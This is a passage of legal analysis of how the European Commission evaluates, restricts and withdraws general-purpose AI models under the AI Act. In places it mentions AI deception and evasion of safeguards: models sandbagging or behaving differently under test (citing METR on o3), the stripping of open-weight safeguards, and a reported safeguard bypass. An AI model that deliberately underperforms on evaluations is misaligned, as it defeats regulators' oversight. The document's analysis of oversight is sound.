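The AI Office can test a model with its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 4 of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission normally finds these experts through a public call for expressions of interest and may keep a list for later use. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the service under the EU's procurement rules.

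Article 3 lists the connections the Commission must consider when judging an expert's independence. They include ownership, management, staff or resources shared with an AI provider, and earlier evaluations for the Commission. The Commission must also consider contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the 12 months before the evaluation, but a recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert.

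Uuk considered this too weak. He noted that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the previous five years. A focus on contracts also leaves out research grants, advisory board seats and free computing time. But he accepted that strict rules would leave too few evaluators for now, and suggested admitting people straight from industry until August 2028 and tightening the rules afterwards. He also wanted to bar experts from taking jobs with model providers for 12 months after an appointment, a restriction the Implementing Regulation does not include.

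The AI Act makes the shortage worse in one respect. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate their own models, and the code of practice expects them to involve external evaluators. Experts from 19 organisations took part in an AI Office workshop on the qualifications of such evaluators in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. An organisation that tests models for several companies gains the experience the Commission needs, but each contract weakens its claim to independence.

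Providers may submit reasoned observations if they think an expert lacks the required independence or expertise. The Commission may end the appointment only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this. (The termination clause cites the wrong paragraph, apparently because of a drafting error.) The regulation does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers an objection.

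CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet firms, opposed direct appointments from the scientific panel in its consultation response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It argued that the Act does not task the panel with conducting evaluations. This argument is weak because Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel. The association's concern about impartiality is more convincing. An expert who voted for an alert about a model could later be appointed to test it, and might be reluctant to find that the alert was mistaken. The panel's rules require the Commission to check whether an appointment would compromise the expert's current work for the panel, but not whether that work would compromise the evaluation.

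### The dispute over weights and logging

The Commission published a draft of the Implementing Regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). PPC Land (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* described its provisions on access, and the responses from CCIA Europe and Uuk identified further gaps. The main differences from the July text are these:

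| Subject | March draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access | One item in the list of possible forms of access | Still possible, and expressly not the limit |
| Deadline for access | Not among the details the decision had to specify | The decision must set one |
| Logging | The company may have to "disable and remove" it | The company may have to disable it |
| Experts' past contracts | 12 months | At least 12 months |
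| Experts' declaration of interests | Not required | Required |
| Company's objection to an expert | No procedure | Reasoned observations |
| Method of sharing real-time data | The Commission decides | The Commission decides, but may first invite proposals from the company |

CCIA Europe called the access in the draft unlimited and disproportionate. It wanted the Commission to prefer programming interfaces and to use any access to the model only as a last resort. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that employee-level access would mean something different at each company, PPC Land reported. The association instead proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives".

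The July text ties access to the evaluation's objectives, which partly satisfies AI & Partners, but it keeps the reference to employees. It does not rank the forms of access or describe testing as a last resort. Article 92 of the Act supports the Commission on this point, at least for systemic risks, because it lets the AI Office investigate such risks without first requesting documents.

The argument for giving evaluators more than a programming interface is that a model may behave differently under test. Uuk cites an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR warned in April 2025 that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have performed badly on purpose without the testers noticing. This shows the limits of testing from outside, but it is less clear that the evaluators needed the weights. According to Uuk, they lacked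 access to the model's internal reasoning, which a company can show without releasing the weights. Uuk also recommended testing each model with and without its safety measures, because these may hide a dangerous ability. The July text does not mention this, but the list of forms of access is open enough for a decision to require it.

Access to the weights carries a serious risk because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards, and every additional person or computer with access gives a thief another opportunity. How much the risk grows depends on whether evaluators receive a copy or work on the company's own servers, which the regulation leaves to each decision. The regulation requires the Commission to assess experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and the experts must maintain appropriate security throughout the appointment.

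CCIA Europe's strongest objection is to turning off logging during evaluations. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect them against cyberattack, and security teams use logs to discover who entered a system and what they took. If someone stole an evaluator's password while logging was off, the provider might never find out. The association also warned that providers could breach other laws that require logs, such as data protection law. It suggested using controlled test environments in which logging stays on.

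Uuk welcomed the power to disable logging, because a company that watches the tests could adapt the model's behaviour. Both sides have a point, but addressing one concern makes the other harder to address. Testing on the company's servers keeps the weights in one place but makes it easiest for the company to watch. Testing on the Commission's own computers solves that problem but creates a second copy of the weights to protect.

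The July text does not require the company to remove its logging tools, and it limits the power to logs of the Commission's own access, so the company can continue to log everyone else's access. The text still does not expressly require the Commission to keep its own record. If the Commission kept one and gave it to the company after the evaluation or in a security emergency, investigators could trace a theft without the company seeing the test questions beforehand.

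### An example from complaint to evaluation

Suppose the bank's scoring system uses the company's model to read letters in which loan applicants explain their income. In its documentation, the company tells downstream firms that the model is equally accurate in all official EU languages. The bank finds that the model misreads far more letters in Hungarian than in German, asks the company for its test results and gets no reply.

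The bank completes the Commission's form, explaining that it built its system on the model and citing the duty in Article 53 to inform downstream firms. It attaches the documentation, its emails and some misread letters with the names removed. The two-week limit for alerts from the scientific panel does not apply to complaints, so the bank cannot be sure when the AI Office will act.

The AI Office decides against a structured dialogue, and the Commission requests the technical documentation and all language tests within four weeks. The company replies on time, truthfully and completely, but its tests covered only six languages, not including Hungarian, so the AI Office cannot tell from the reply whether the claim about Hungarian is true. It concludes that the information is insufficient and consults the AI Board.

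The Commission then adopts a decision requesting access. It asks for a programming interface to the version of the model that the bank uses, with capacity for 20,000 questions a day, within ten working days. It also requires the company to switch off logging for the test account, so that nobody can tune the model to the test letters. It does not ask for the weights, because the evaluator only needs to compare answers. The Commission would have a better case for requesting the weights if the AI Office were investigating whether the model could help carry out a cyberattack and might be hiding that ability.

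The Commission appoints a language specialist from its standing list. The company objects that the specialist tested a competitor's model under contract eight months earlier. The contract falls within the 12-month period, so the Commission has to consider it, but it decides that one completed job does not prove a lack of independence. The specialist runs 2,000 letters through the model, each in German and in Hungarian, and finds three times as many errors in the Hungarian versions, which gives the Commission independent evidence that the documentation is wrong.

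## Which measures the Commission may request

In the Hungarian example, the Commission has evidence that a company's documentation is wrong, and Article 93 of the AI Act sets out what it may ask the company to do about it. Under the first paragraph, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request three kinds of step from providers "where necessary and appropriate":

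- point (a): appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- point (b): mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- point (c): restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Digital Omnibus left this wording unchanged.

The condition "where necessary and appropriate" applies to all three points. For example, if a provider corrects its documentation before the Commission writes, a request is no longer necessary. The word "may" means that the Commission does not have to act. Only providers can receive a request, so the Commission cannot use Article 93 against a bank that builds on the model or a website that hosts copies of it.

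### Correcting breaches of the general duties

Point (a) covers the general duties of model providers, and the Commission can use it without first testing the model. For example, if a company has published no training summary, anyone can see the breach, and the Commission can ask for the summary straight away.

The Commission can only ask for what these duties require. Article 53 obliges the company to give downstream firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but not to make a model that reads Hungarian well. The company could therefore comply by documenting that the model makes three times as many errors in Hungarian as in German. It might prefer to improve the model until the original claim is true, but the Commission could not insist on that under point (a). With accurate documentation, the bank would have to decide for itself whether to use the model for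 Hungarian letters.

The Commission could ask a company to change its copyright policy so that its data collection respects rights holders' reservations. It would find it much harder to justify asking the company to retrain an existing model without certain works, because Article 53 requires a copyright policy but does not mention retraining.

### Mitigating a systemic risk

Under point (b), the evidence must come from an evaluation by the AI Office or by experts the Commission has appointed. An alarming test report from the provider or a foreign government's testing institute may persuade the AI Office to start an evaluation but cannot replace one. Point (b) does not distinguish between the two grounds for an evaluation, so one begun to check compliance can also support a request for mitigation.

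The Act does not define "serious and substantiated concern". In ordinary language, the possible harm must be grave and the Commission must have evidence for it, but it does not need proof. If a model writes working attack code in 30 of 100 trials, the Commission does not have to wait for a criminal to use the code before requesting measures.

The concern must relate to a systemic risk, and a powerful model does not automatically present one. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the Act's classification rules should cover a model only if it has high-impact capabilities and also presents a systemic risk as the Act defines it. Otherwise, even a model with near-perfect safeguards would count as a systemic risk merely for being among the most advanced. Similarly, under point (b), an evaluator who obtains attack code only after switching off the safeguards has demonstrated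 a capability, but whether this justifies serious concern depends on how easily other people could get round the safeguards too.

The Act does not list the possible mitigation measures either. They could include filters on the company's servers, retraining the model to refuse certain tasks, checks on who may use a dangerous function, or better protection of the model's weights. Point (b) does not require the company to have broken any rule. It would apply if the company had tested its model carefully and the Commission's evaluators still found a danger that it had missed.

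### The omission of Article 55

Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. These are the most important duties for companies with the most advanced models. Read literally, Article 93 therefore does not allow the Commission simply to ask a provider to comply with Article 55.

Suppose the Commission requests a company's security records and learns that forty engineers share one password to the weights of its most advanced model. This is probably a breach of the cybersecurity duty, but the Commission cannot request a correction under point (a). A request under point (b) requires an evaluation. The Commission cannot start one to check compliance, because that ground requires insufficient information and the company has already provided all the information needed. After consulting the AI Board, it can still start one to investigate the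 systemic risk that would arise if someone stole the weights. If the evaluation confirms a serious concern, the Commission can request better protection.

A late incident report is harder to deal with, because testing the model would not show when the company learned of the incident or why it kept quiet. The Future of Life Institute, in its overview of the enforcement rules, reads Article 101 as a "free-standing power" to fine providers that break their obligations, so the Commission could fine the company for the infringement. The fine would punish the past breach, but the Commission would use a request under Article 93 to specify what the company should do next.

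Good arguments support a broader reading. The Commission can enforce all of Chapter V, including Article 55. Recital 164 describes requests for measures as a way to enforce providers' obligations, with no exception for those on systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute likewise describes point (a) as covering providers' "obligations", and Christoph writes that the AI Office can require a provider to comply with its obligations when it finds a breach. Neither discusses the omission of Article 55 from point (a), so their summaries are weak evidence that the omission makes no difference.

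The duty to cooperate with the Commission, which is in Article 53 and therefore within point (a), is not a sound basis for requesting compliance with Article 55. One could argue that a company that refuses to correct its cybersecurity is failing to cooperate. But the duty applies when the Commission exercises its powers, so this argument assumes that the Commission already has the power in question. It would also make the limit to Articles 53 and 54 meaningless.

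The literal reading has more support in the text. Article 91, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, refers to documents under "Articles 53 and 55", so the legislature named Article 55 where it wanted to include it. Recitals can help interpret an unclear provision but cannot add an article to a clear list.

The drafting history also makes a last-minute slip unlikely. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note of 28 November, contains an early draft of Article 93. Point (a) of that draft referred to the chapter on "obligations for provider of general purpose AI models", while a separate chapter contained the duties for systemic-risk models. *Article 68k*, the version member states' representatives endorsed in February 2024, kept the reference to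 the general chapter.

| Subject | November 2023 draft | February 2024 text | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties in point (a) | Chapter on general duties | Chapter on general duties | Articles 53 and 54 |
| Mitigation measures | Only after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern | Same | Same |
| Restriction, withdrawal and recall | Examples of mitigation, with the same condition | Separate point without a condition | Separate point without a condition |

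But the history does not prove that the omission was deliberate. In the November draft, the general chapter required every provider to evaluate its model by state-of-the-art methods, so point (a) covered model testing. The final Act requires this only of providers of systemic-risk models, in Article 55. If the negotiators wanted the Commission to be able to request compliance with that duty, they forgot to adjust point (a) when they moved the duty.

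If the omission was deliberate, one reason may be that the general duties are mostly about paperwork, while Article 55 leaves a company more choice in how it manages risk. The legislature may have wanted the Commission to test a model before telling its maker how to make it safer. This would explain the treatment of risk mitigation but not of incident reports, which are also paperwork.

Providers might not benefit from the literal reading. If the Commission cannot formally request compliance with Article 55, it has one fewer option before it turns to fines. It could still raise the problem informally and give the company time to correct it, and the prospect of a fine of up to 3% of turnover would be a strong incentive to do so. If the Commission wants to make a formal request, its safer course is to carry out an evaluation and use point (b), at least until a court settles the question.

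### Whether withdrawal is a last resort

Point (c) contains the most drastic measures but has no condition of its own, such as an evaluation, a systemic risk or a breach of the Act. In the November draft, restriction, withdrawal and recall were examples of mitigation measures and therefore required the same evaluation and the same level of concern. The February text separated them from mitigation measures, which removed that link.

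Read literally, this would oddly require the Commission to have an evaluation before requesting a filter against attack code, but not before requesting the withdrawal of the whole model. One could avoid this result by reading point (c) as a stronger form of the other two points, available only if the conditions of one of them are met. But nothing in the wording supports such a link, and the Act does attach conditions to similar steps elsewhere. Under Article 79(5), for example, a national authority may itself take an AI system off the market once the operator has failed to take adequate corrective action in time.

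It also makes sense for point (c) to be independent, because a company might refuse for years to document its model or appoint a representative and treat the fines as a cost of doing business. If withdrawal required evidence of a systemic risk, the Commission could not remove the model from the market however long the refusal lasted.

The principle of proportionality makes the choice between these readings less important. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about an EU ban on certain hormones in livestock farming, the Court of Justice said that a measure must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. If several appropriate measures are available, the authority must choose the least onerous, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim.

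The Commission may request measures under Article 93 where "necessary and appropriate", while national authorities may ask the Commission to act under Article 88 where "necessary and proportionate". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* mentions proportionality only in connection with fines. The difference in wording can have little effect, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law that the Commission must respect even if a provision does not mention it.

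Commentators expect the Commission to use point (c) sparingly. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as measures for "serious cases", and Christoph speaks of "the most extreme case". Neither phrase comes from Article 93. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases in which these dialogues are not sufficient. It does not require the Commission to request mitigation before withdrawal.

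Withdrawal is a last resort only in that the Commission must be able to explain why a milder measure would not work; it does not have to try every milder measure first. Withdrawing a model would clearly be disproportionate if the company were three weeks late with its training summary. But the Commission could go straight to withdrawal if a model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon and evaluators have defeated every safeguard the company has proposed.

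The shared password is a harder case. Under a literal reading of point (c), the Commission could ask the company to suspend sales until it has secured the weights, even though the Commission could not ask it to secure them under point (a). The company would object that the Commission was avoiding the conditions for requesting mitigation. The Commission would reply that, without an evaluation, Article 93 did not allow it to request anything milder. A court would probably expect the Commission to carry out the evaluation, unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

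### What withdrawing a model means

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. In the definitions reproduced by Osborne Clarke, withdrawal means any measure that aims to stop further supply of a system still in the supply chain. Recall means any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after the provider has made it available to deployers. Article 93 applies both terms to models without adapting the definitions.

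The meaning of a restriction is clearer, because the Act defines "making available on the market" for models as well as systems. The term means supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A restriction could therefore limit who receives the model, which functions they receive, or the form in which they receive it. For instance, the company might have to supply the model only through its own servers, or only to customers whose identity it has checked.

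The definitions for systems can be a guide to the other two terms. To withdraw a model, the provider would stop supplying it to new customers and try to stop resellers and cloud platforms from passing it on. To recall it, the provider would also try to end its use by firms that already have it, by disabling access or asking them to delete their copies. The definition of recall refers to deployers, but a model usually goes to downstream providers such as the bank, so a recall would have to reach them as well.

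The distinction between withdrawal and recall works for a model that customers download. The two are almost the same for a model on the company's own servers, because customers have no copy and the company ends both supply and use when it stops answering their questions.

A withdrawal would also cover the company's own products because, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, a model that its maker builds into its own system is on the market once that system is. The company in the example could therefore not comply by closing its programming interface while the chatbot continued to run on the same model. It could keep the chatbot by switching it to another model.

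Both definitions concern a measure's aim. If they apply by analogy, a provider that had taken every reasonable step would have complied even if some copies remained. But a provider cannot be certain that a court would accept the analogy, and it may face a fine if it does too little. A clear request would therefore name the model versions and supply channels and list the steps the provider has to take, rather than rely on the words "withdraw" and "recall" alone.

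### A model offered only through an interface

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or stop it for all customers at once. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a US example. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from that model and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to a small group of users. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique the government had cited for bypassing the safeguards.

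The US government issued this order under national-security powers and did not publish its legal basis, so it is no guide to what Article 93 permits. But it shows that a partial restriction can become total if the company cannot technically separate its users. An EU request would normally depend on where customers are, which a company can estimate from billing and internet addresses. The Commission should still find out what the company can separate before deciding that a partial restriction is the milder option.

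Suppose an evaluation shows that the chatbot company's model can write working attack code. The Commission could request that the company run a classifier on its servers to block such tasks, except for security firms whose identity it has checked. The classifier would immediately protect the chatbot and every downstream product, including those whose makers didn't know about the problem. Users might still find ways around it, so the company would have to keep testing it.

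The classifier would mainly burden people with legitimate reasons to ask about attacks. If they send 100,000 harmless questions a day and the classifier blocks 1% of them, 1,000 go unanswered. Small security firms might also struggle to get onto the list of trusted users. Withdrawing the model would protect the public more reliably, but it would take the model away from the bank, which never asks it for code. The classifier is therefore the more proportionate measure if it works.

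In the US case, Anthropic objected that other public models had comparable capabilities. An attacker who loses one model can switch to another, which reduces the benefit of any restriction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks, so restricting a closed model may delay a danger by only months. The delay can still be worthwhile if software makers use it to repair the weaknesses that the model can exploit.

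Article 93 has no rule on when a restriction ends. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found none that fully specifies when a stopped system may restart. The Commission could set an end condition in the request itself, for example by allowing full access to return once independent testers have failed to bypass the classifier in an agreed number of attempts. Without such a condition, a restriction might continue after it is no longer needed.

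### A model whose weights anyone can download

If a company has published its model's weights, a recall cannot reach every copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the release of weights as irreversible, because people can keep copies on their own computers or upload them elsewhere after the company removes the original. The company can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

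Safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people with access to an open-weight model can trivially disable protective tools supplied with it, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable their safeguards. The Commission mostly cannot use Article 93 against the people who make these versions, because removing safeguards usually takes far less compute than the retraining that would make them model providers.

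The Commission would also have difficulty getting copies removed from the websites that host them. The Act defines a distributor as a firm that makes an AI system available, so a website that hosts only models does not meet the definition. The Commission could ask the original company to request the removal of copies, but Article 93 gives the Commission no power to address the website directly. The company may not be able to force the website to act either, because common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, give users a permanent and irrevocable right to use and share the work.

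For a dangerous open-weight model, the Commission could plausibly ask the company to take four steps:

- remove the weights from its own website and its accounts on sharing platforms;
- ask other hosts to delete their copies;
- warn known users about the danger;
- publish a safer version, if it can make one.

This would make the model harder to find for people who have not yet downloaded it, and some careful firms would switch to the safer version. It would do little to stop a criminal who already has the weights.

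A full recall of an open model would mostly harm law-abiding users. A hospital may run the model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building, and it may have no equivalent alternative. A university may need that exact version to repeat an experiment. If the Commission requested a full recall, these users would probably delete their copies while the people who caused the concern kept theirs. The recall would be difficult to defend as "appropriate", because it would considerably harm third parties and hardly reduce the danger.

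The Commission would have achieved more by acting before the weights were public. It has limited opportunity to do so, because the Act does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. But some companies first offer a model through an interface and publish the weights later. Once the interface is open, the model is on the market, and the AI Office can evaluate it. If the evaluation raised serious concern, the Commission could ask the company to withhold the weights for the time being. Customers could still use the model through the interface, but researchers and firms waiting for the weights would have to wait longer or use another model.

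This seems a reasonable use of the power to restrict availability, since publishing the weights is a new form of supply. The company would argue that a permanent ban on publication was disproportionate, particularly if similar open models were already available. The Commission would therefore have to show what extra danger publishing these weights would create.

### A model on which thousands of firms depend

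Suppose 4,000 firms have built products on a company's model, and an evaluation finds that criminals can misuse a function that lets the model run programs on other computers. Only 200 of the firms use that function. The Commission could ask the company to switch the function off for everyone and restore it customer by customer after security checks. This would deal with the immediate danger without affecting the other 3,800 firms. But the 200 firms would lose part of their products through no fault of their own, and might lose some customers.

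If the dangerous ability is not confined to one function, the Commission might have to request the withdrawal of the model. Immediate withdrawal would stop the danger fastest but could cause serious damage elsewhere. For example, a hospital might lose the system that sorts its urgent messages, and a bank might be unable to process loans. Perez compares different kinds of stop with familiar machines. This case is more like a process plant, which has to be shut down in sequence, than an escalator, which anyone can stop at once by pressing a button.

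A plausible request would therefore have several stages. On the first day, the company would add the strictest filters available and stop accepting new customers for the model. Existing customers would have, say, three months to move to another model, with more time for hospitals and other essential services. The company would tell them which of its models behaves most similarly and help them test it. The danger would decline from the first day but remain until the last customers had moved, so the Commission would have to judge whether the filters were good enough until then.

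Three months may be too short for some firms. The bank could connect its scoring system to a new model in days, but it would have to recheck whether the system treats applicants fairly. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027, the change might also count as a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act defines this as an unplanned change after release that affects a system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The bank might then need a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets those requirements.

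The Commission has to include these losses when it weighs a measure's disadvantages against its aim. This tends to protect the providers with the most customers, because withdrawing a widely used model causes far greater losses than withdrawing an obscure one, even though a flaw in the widely used model can also do more harm. The Commission could reduce these losses by using information requests beforehand to learn how many firms depend on a model, for which services, and how quickly they could switch to another.

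## The legal force of requests, commitments, interim orders and fines

The Commission can respond to a problem with a model in four ways. It can request a corrective step under Article 93, or accept a commitment, a step the provider offers and the Commission makes binding. It can also issue an interim order, which imposes an urgent step on provisional evidence, or fine the provider for something it did or failed to do. The AI Act does not make clear whether a request is binding or what happens if a provider breaks a commitment, and its section on models does not mention interim orders.

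### Whether a request binds

In an earlier example, an evaluation showed that the company's model could write working attack code, and the Commission requested a classifier to block such tasks. The company may think the classifier is pointless and want to refuse.

The wording of Article 93 supports the argument that requested measures do not bind a provider in the way a decision does. In the European Commission's online text, the Commission "may request" measures under paragraph 1 but makes commitments binding "by decision" under paragraph 3. Under the EU treaties, a decision binds its addressee. The legislature could have used the same words for requested measures if it had wanted them to bind in the same way. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, Articles 91 and 92 also follow the power to request information or access with a sentence obliging the provider to supply it, while Article 93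 has no such sentence.

The main argument that requested measures are binding comes from the rules on fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists failure to comply with a requested measure as a ground for a fine, separate from infringing the Act. This separate ground would seem to serve no purpose if providers were free to refuse. The word "request" does not show that a provider has a choice, because the Act also uses it for information and access, which providers must supply. The Commission even requests access by decision, under Article 2 of its Implementing Regulation.

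EU courts would judge a request by its effects more than by its name. The leading authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court, IBM/Commission, Case 60/81* (1981). In December 1980, the Commission told IBM by letter that it had opened a competition procedure against the company, and enclosed a statement of objections, the document that sets out its case. IBM asked the Court to annul both the opening of the procedure and the statement. The Court held that a company can challenge any measure with binding legal effects that affects its interests by bringing about "a distinct change in [its] legal position". It also held that the form of the measure does not, in principle, matter. The Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, called this test settled case-law in its report for 2002.

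IBM lost because both steps were only preparation for a later decision. They required the company to defend itself but not to change its marketing practices. The statement of objections might alert IBM to a real risk of a fine, but the Court called this "merely a consequence of fact".

The AI company could rely on that passage to argue that the request is only a warning. A request carries no penalty by itself, and before fining the company the Commission has to open separate proceedings, send preliminary findings and hear the company.

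But the comparison with IBM is weak. Any fine on IBM would have been for its marketing practices, and the statement of objections did not affect whether those were lawful. Article 101, by contrast, lets the Commission fine a provider for ignoring its request. A company that has tested its model carefully and broken no rule can be fined for lacking a classifier only if the Commission has requested one.

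This is closer to *Cimenteries*, a 1967 case that the Court distinguished in IBM. Cement companies had notified the Commission of an agreement between them, and the notification protected them from fines while the Commission examined the agreement. After a preliminary examination, the Commission told them that the protection had ended. According to an extract published by CVCE (2012), a research centre on European integration, the Court held that this communication was a decision and "not a mere opinion", because it changed the companies' legal position.

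The need for separate proceedings does not help the company much either, because the Commission needs the same proceedings to fine a provider for having no copyright policy, and the duty to have one is undoubtedly binding. In IBM, the Court also accepted that a company can challenge an act adopted before the final decision if the act has binding effects and concludes a separate, special procedure. A request for mitigation arguably concludes such a procedure, because it ends the evaluation of the model, and any later proceedings would concern the company's failure to comply.

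A formal, final request is therefore probably binding, although no EU court has yet ruled on Article 93. The argument is strongest for requests to mitigate risks or withdraw a model, because these can create a new duty. A request that the company correct its claims about Hungarian mostly repeats what Article 53 already requires, and adds a deadline or a particular method.

It may still be hard to tell whether a letter is a request, because Article 93, unlike the rules on requests for information and access, does not specify what a request must contain. If an official writes that the AI Office "would welcome" a stronger filter while the discussion is still open, the letter is probably not binding, whatever its heading. The Commission can prevent a dispute by citing Article 93(1), describing the measure exactly, setting a deadline and mentioning Article 101. The company's ability to go to court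 before any fine also depends on whether the letter is binding.

The Commission cannot itself install the classifier or switch off the company's servers, so even a binding request depends on the company's cooperation and the threat of a fine.

### Dialogue and commitments

As with information requests, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue before it requests a measure, but it does not have to, so the lack of a dialogue does not in itself make a request unlawful. The provider's right to a hearing is a separate matter. A provider can ask for a dialogue but cannot start one, so it depends on the AI Office for the chance to make binding commitments, which Article 93(3) provides for only if the provider offers them during the dialogue.

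Only providers of models with systemic risk can use this procedure, and only for measures to mitigate a systemic risk at EU level. The company could not use it to settle the Hungarian case. It could promise to correct its documentation, and that might satisfy the AI Office, but the Commission could not make the promise binding under Article 93(3).

In the case of the attack code, the company might offer to run a classifier, have outsiders test it every month and check the identity of security firms that need an exemption. The company knows its own systems, so it can propose measures that work with them, and it avoids a dispute over whether it broke the Act. The Commission gets a remedy sooner and does not have to prove an infringement.

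If the Commission accepts the commitments a provider offers, it adopts a decision that makes them binding and declares that there are "no further grounds for action". After that, it cannot request a different classifier for the same risk merely because it has changed its mind. The decision does not establish whether the provider complied with the Act, and the Commission can still act on other problems, such as a missing summary of the training content.

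A company should be careful about how much it offers. In *Alrosa* (2010), a competition case about the supply of rough diamonds, the Court of Justice accepted that companies' commitments may go further than anything the Commission could have imposed. The Commission only had to check that the commitments addressed its concerns and that the companies had not offered less onerous ones that would also have done so. If the Court applied the same reasoning to AI models, a company that had offered monthly tests could not easily complain later that they were excessive.

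Article 93(3) resembles provisions in two older laws. The Digital Services Act allows the largest online platforms and search engines to offer commitments, and Regulation 1/2003, which governs the enforcement of EU competition law, allows companies under investigation to do so. Both have fuller rules:

| | AI Act, model providers | Digital Services Act | EU competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a company can offer commitments | During a structured dialogue | During formal proceedings | After the Commission's preliminary assessment |
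| What they must do | Mitigate an EU-level systemic risk | Ensure compliance | Meet the Commission's concerns |
| Maximum fine for breaking them | No express provision | 6% of worldwide turnover | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Maximum daily penalty to enforce them | No express provision | 5% of average daily turnover | 5% of average daily turnover |

Fines for breaking commitments can be large. In 2009, Microsoft promised the Commission that it would offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. The choice screen was missing from a later version for more than a year. In 2013, the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking this commitment, without having to prove the original competition case.

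Article 101 of the AI Act does not list a broken commitment among the grounds for a fine. The Commission could argue that a provider that breaks a commitment has infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act, but Article 93(3) gives the Commission a power and imposes no express duty on the provider. A safer course would be to request the promised measure under Article 93(1) and fine the provider if it refuses. This could take months, particularly if the Commission accepted the commitments without an evaluation and now needs one before it can request mitigation.

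### Closing and reopening a case

Under Article 5 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, the Commission may open proceedings to consider a fine, but it can request measures without opening proceedings first. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings by decision under Article 6. If a downstream provider's complaint led to the proceedings, the Commission must let the complainant comment before closing them.

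The Commission can reopen closed proceedings, including when:

- the measures it requested are ineffective;
- the provider does not respect binding commitments;
- the closing decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks of the model have changed significantly.

The word "including" means there may be other grounds. Even the listed grounds are broader than those in the Digital Services Act and competition law, which allow the Commission to reopen a case after commitments only if the facts have changed materially, the company has broken its commitments or the information was wrong. Under the AI Act, a company could install exactly the classifier the Commission asked for and still have its case reopened because users had found a way round it.

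The draft of this rule would have let the Commission reopen proceedings "at any time", according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). CCIA Europe complained that the draft created "a permanent state of legal uncertainty", and wanted the Commission to reopen cases only on significant new evidence. The July text drops the words "at any time" but sets no time limit. The objection has some force where the company has done everything asked of it. But attackers keep finding new ways round safeguards, and the Commission would be unable to respond if closed cases could never be reopened.

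Article 6 does not fully cover commitments, because a dialogue can take place before the Commission has opened any proceedings, which leaves nothing to reopen. Article 93 has no rule for this situation. The declaration that there are no further grounds for action would presumably protect the provider as long as the facts stayed the same, the information it gave was correct and it kept its commitments.

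### The conditions for interim orders

An evaluation and a dialogue may take too long if people are already suffering harm. Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation therefore allows the Commission to order interim measures, including stopping a provider from making its model available, on these conditions:

- the Commission has not yet opened proceedings;
- the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers;
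- there is a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that on a first look the provider appears to have broken the Act;
- the Commission acts by decision.

The Commission might learn, for example, that criminals are using a company's model to attack hospitals, and that the company released it without the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires. The Commission could then order the company to switch off the relevant function at once. If the company had done this testing and broken no other rule, the Commission could not make this order, however serious the attacks, and would have to request a measure under Article 93 instead.

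Uuk supported the power because failures in a model can spread quickly to downstream firms and their users. He asked the Commission to confirm that it also covers models already on the market. The final text does not say so expressly, but the Act's definitions suggest that it does. "Making available" covers every commercial supply of a model, not only the first, so an order can stop ongoing sales.

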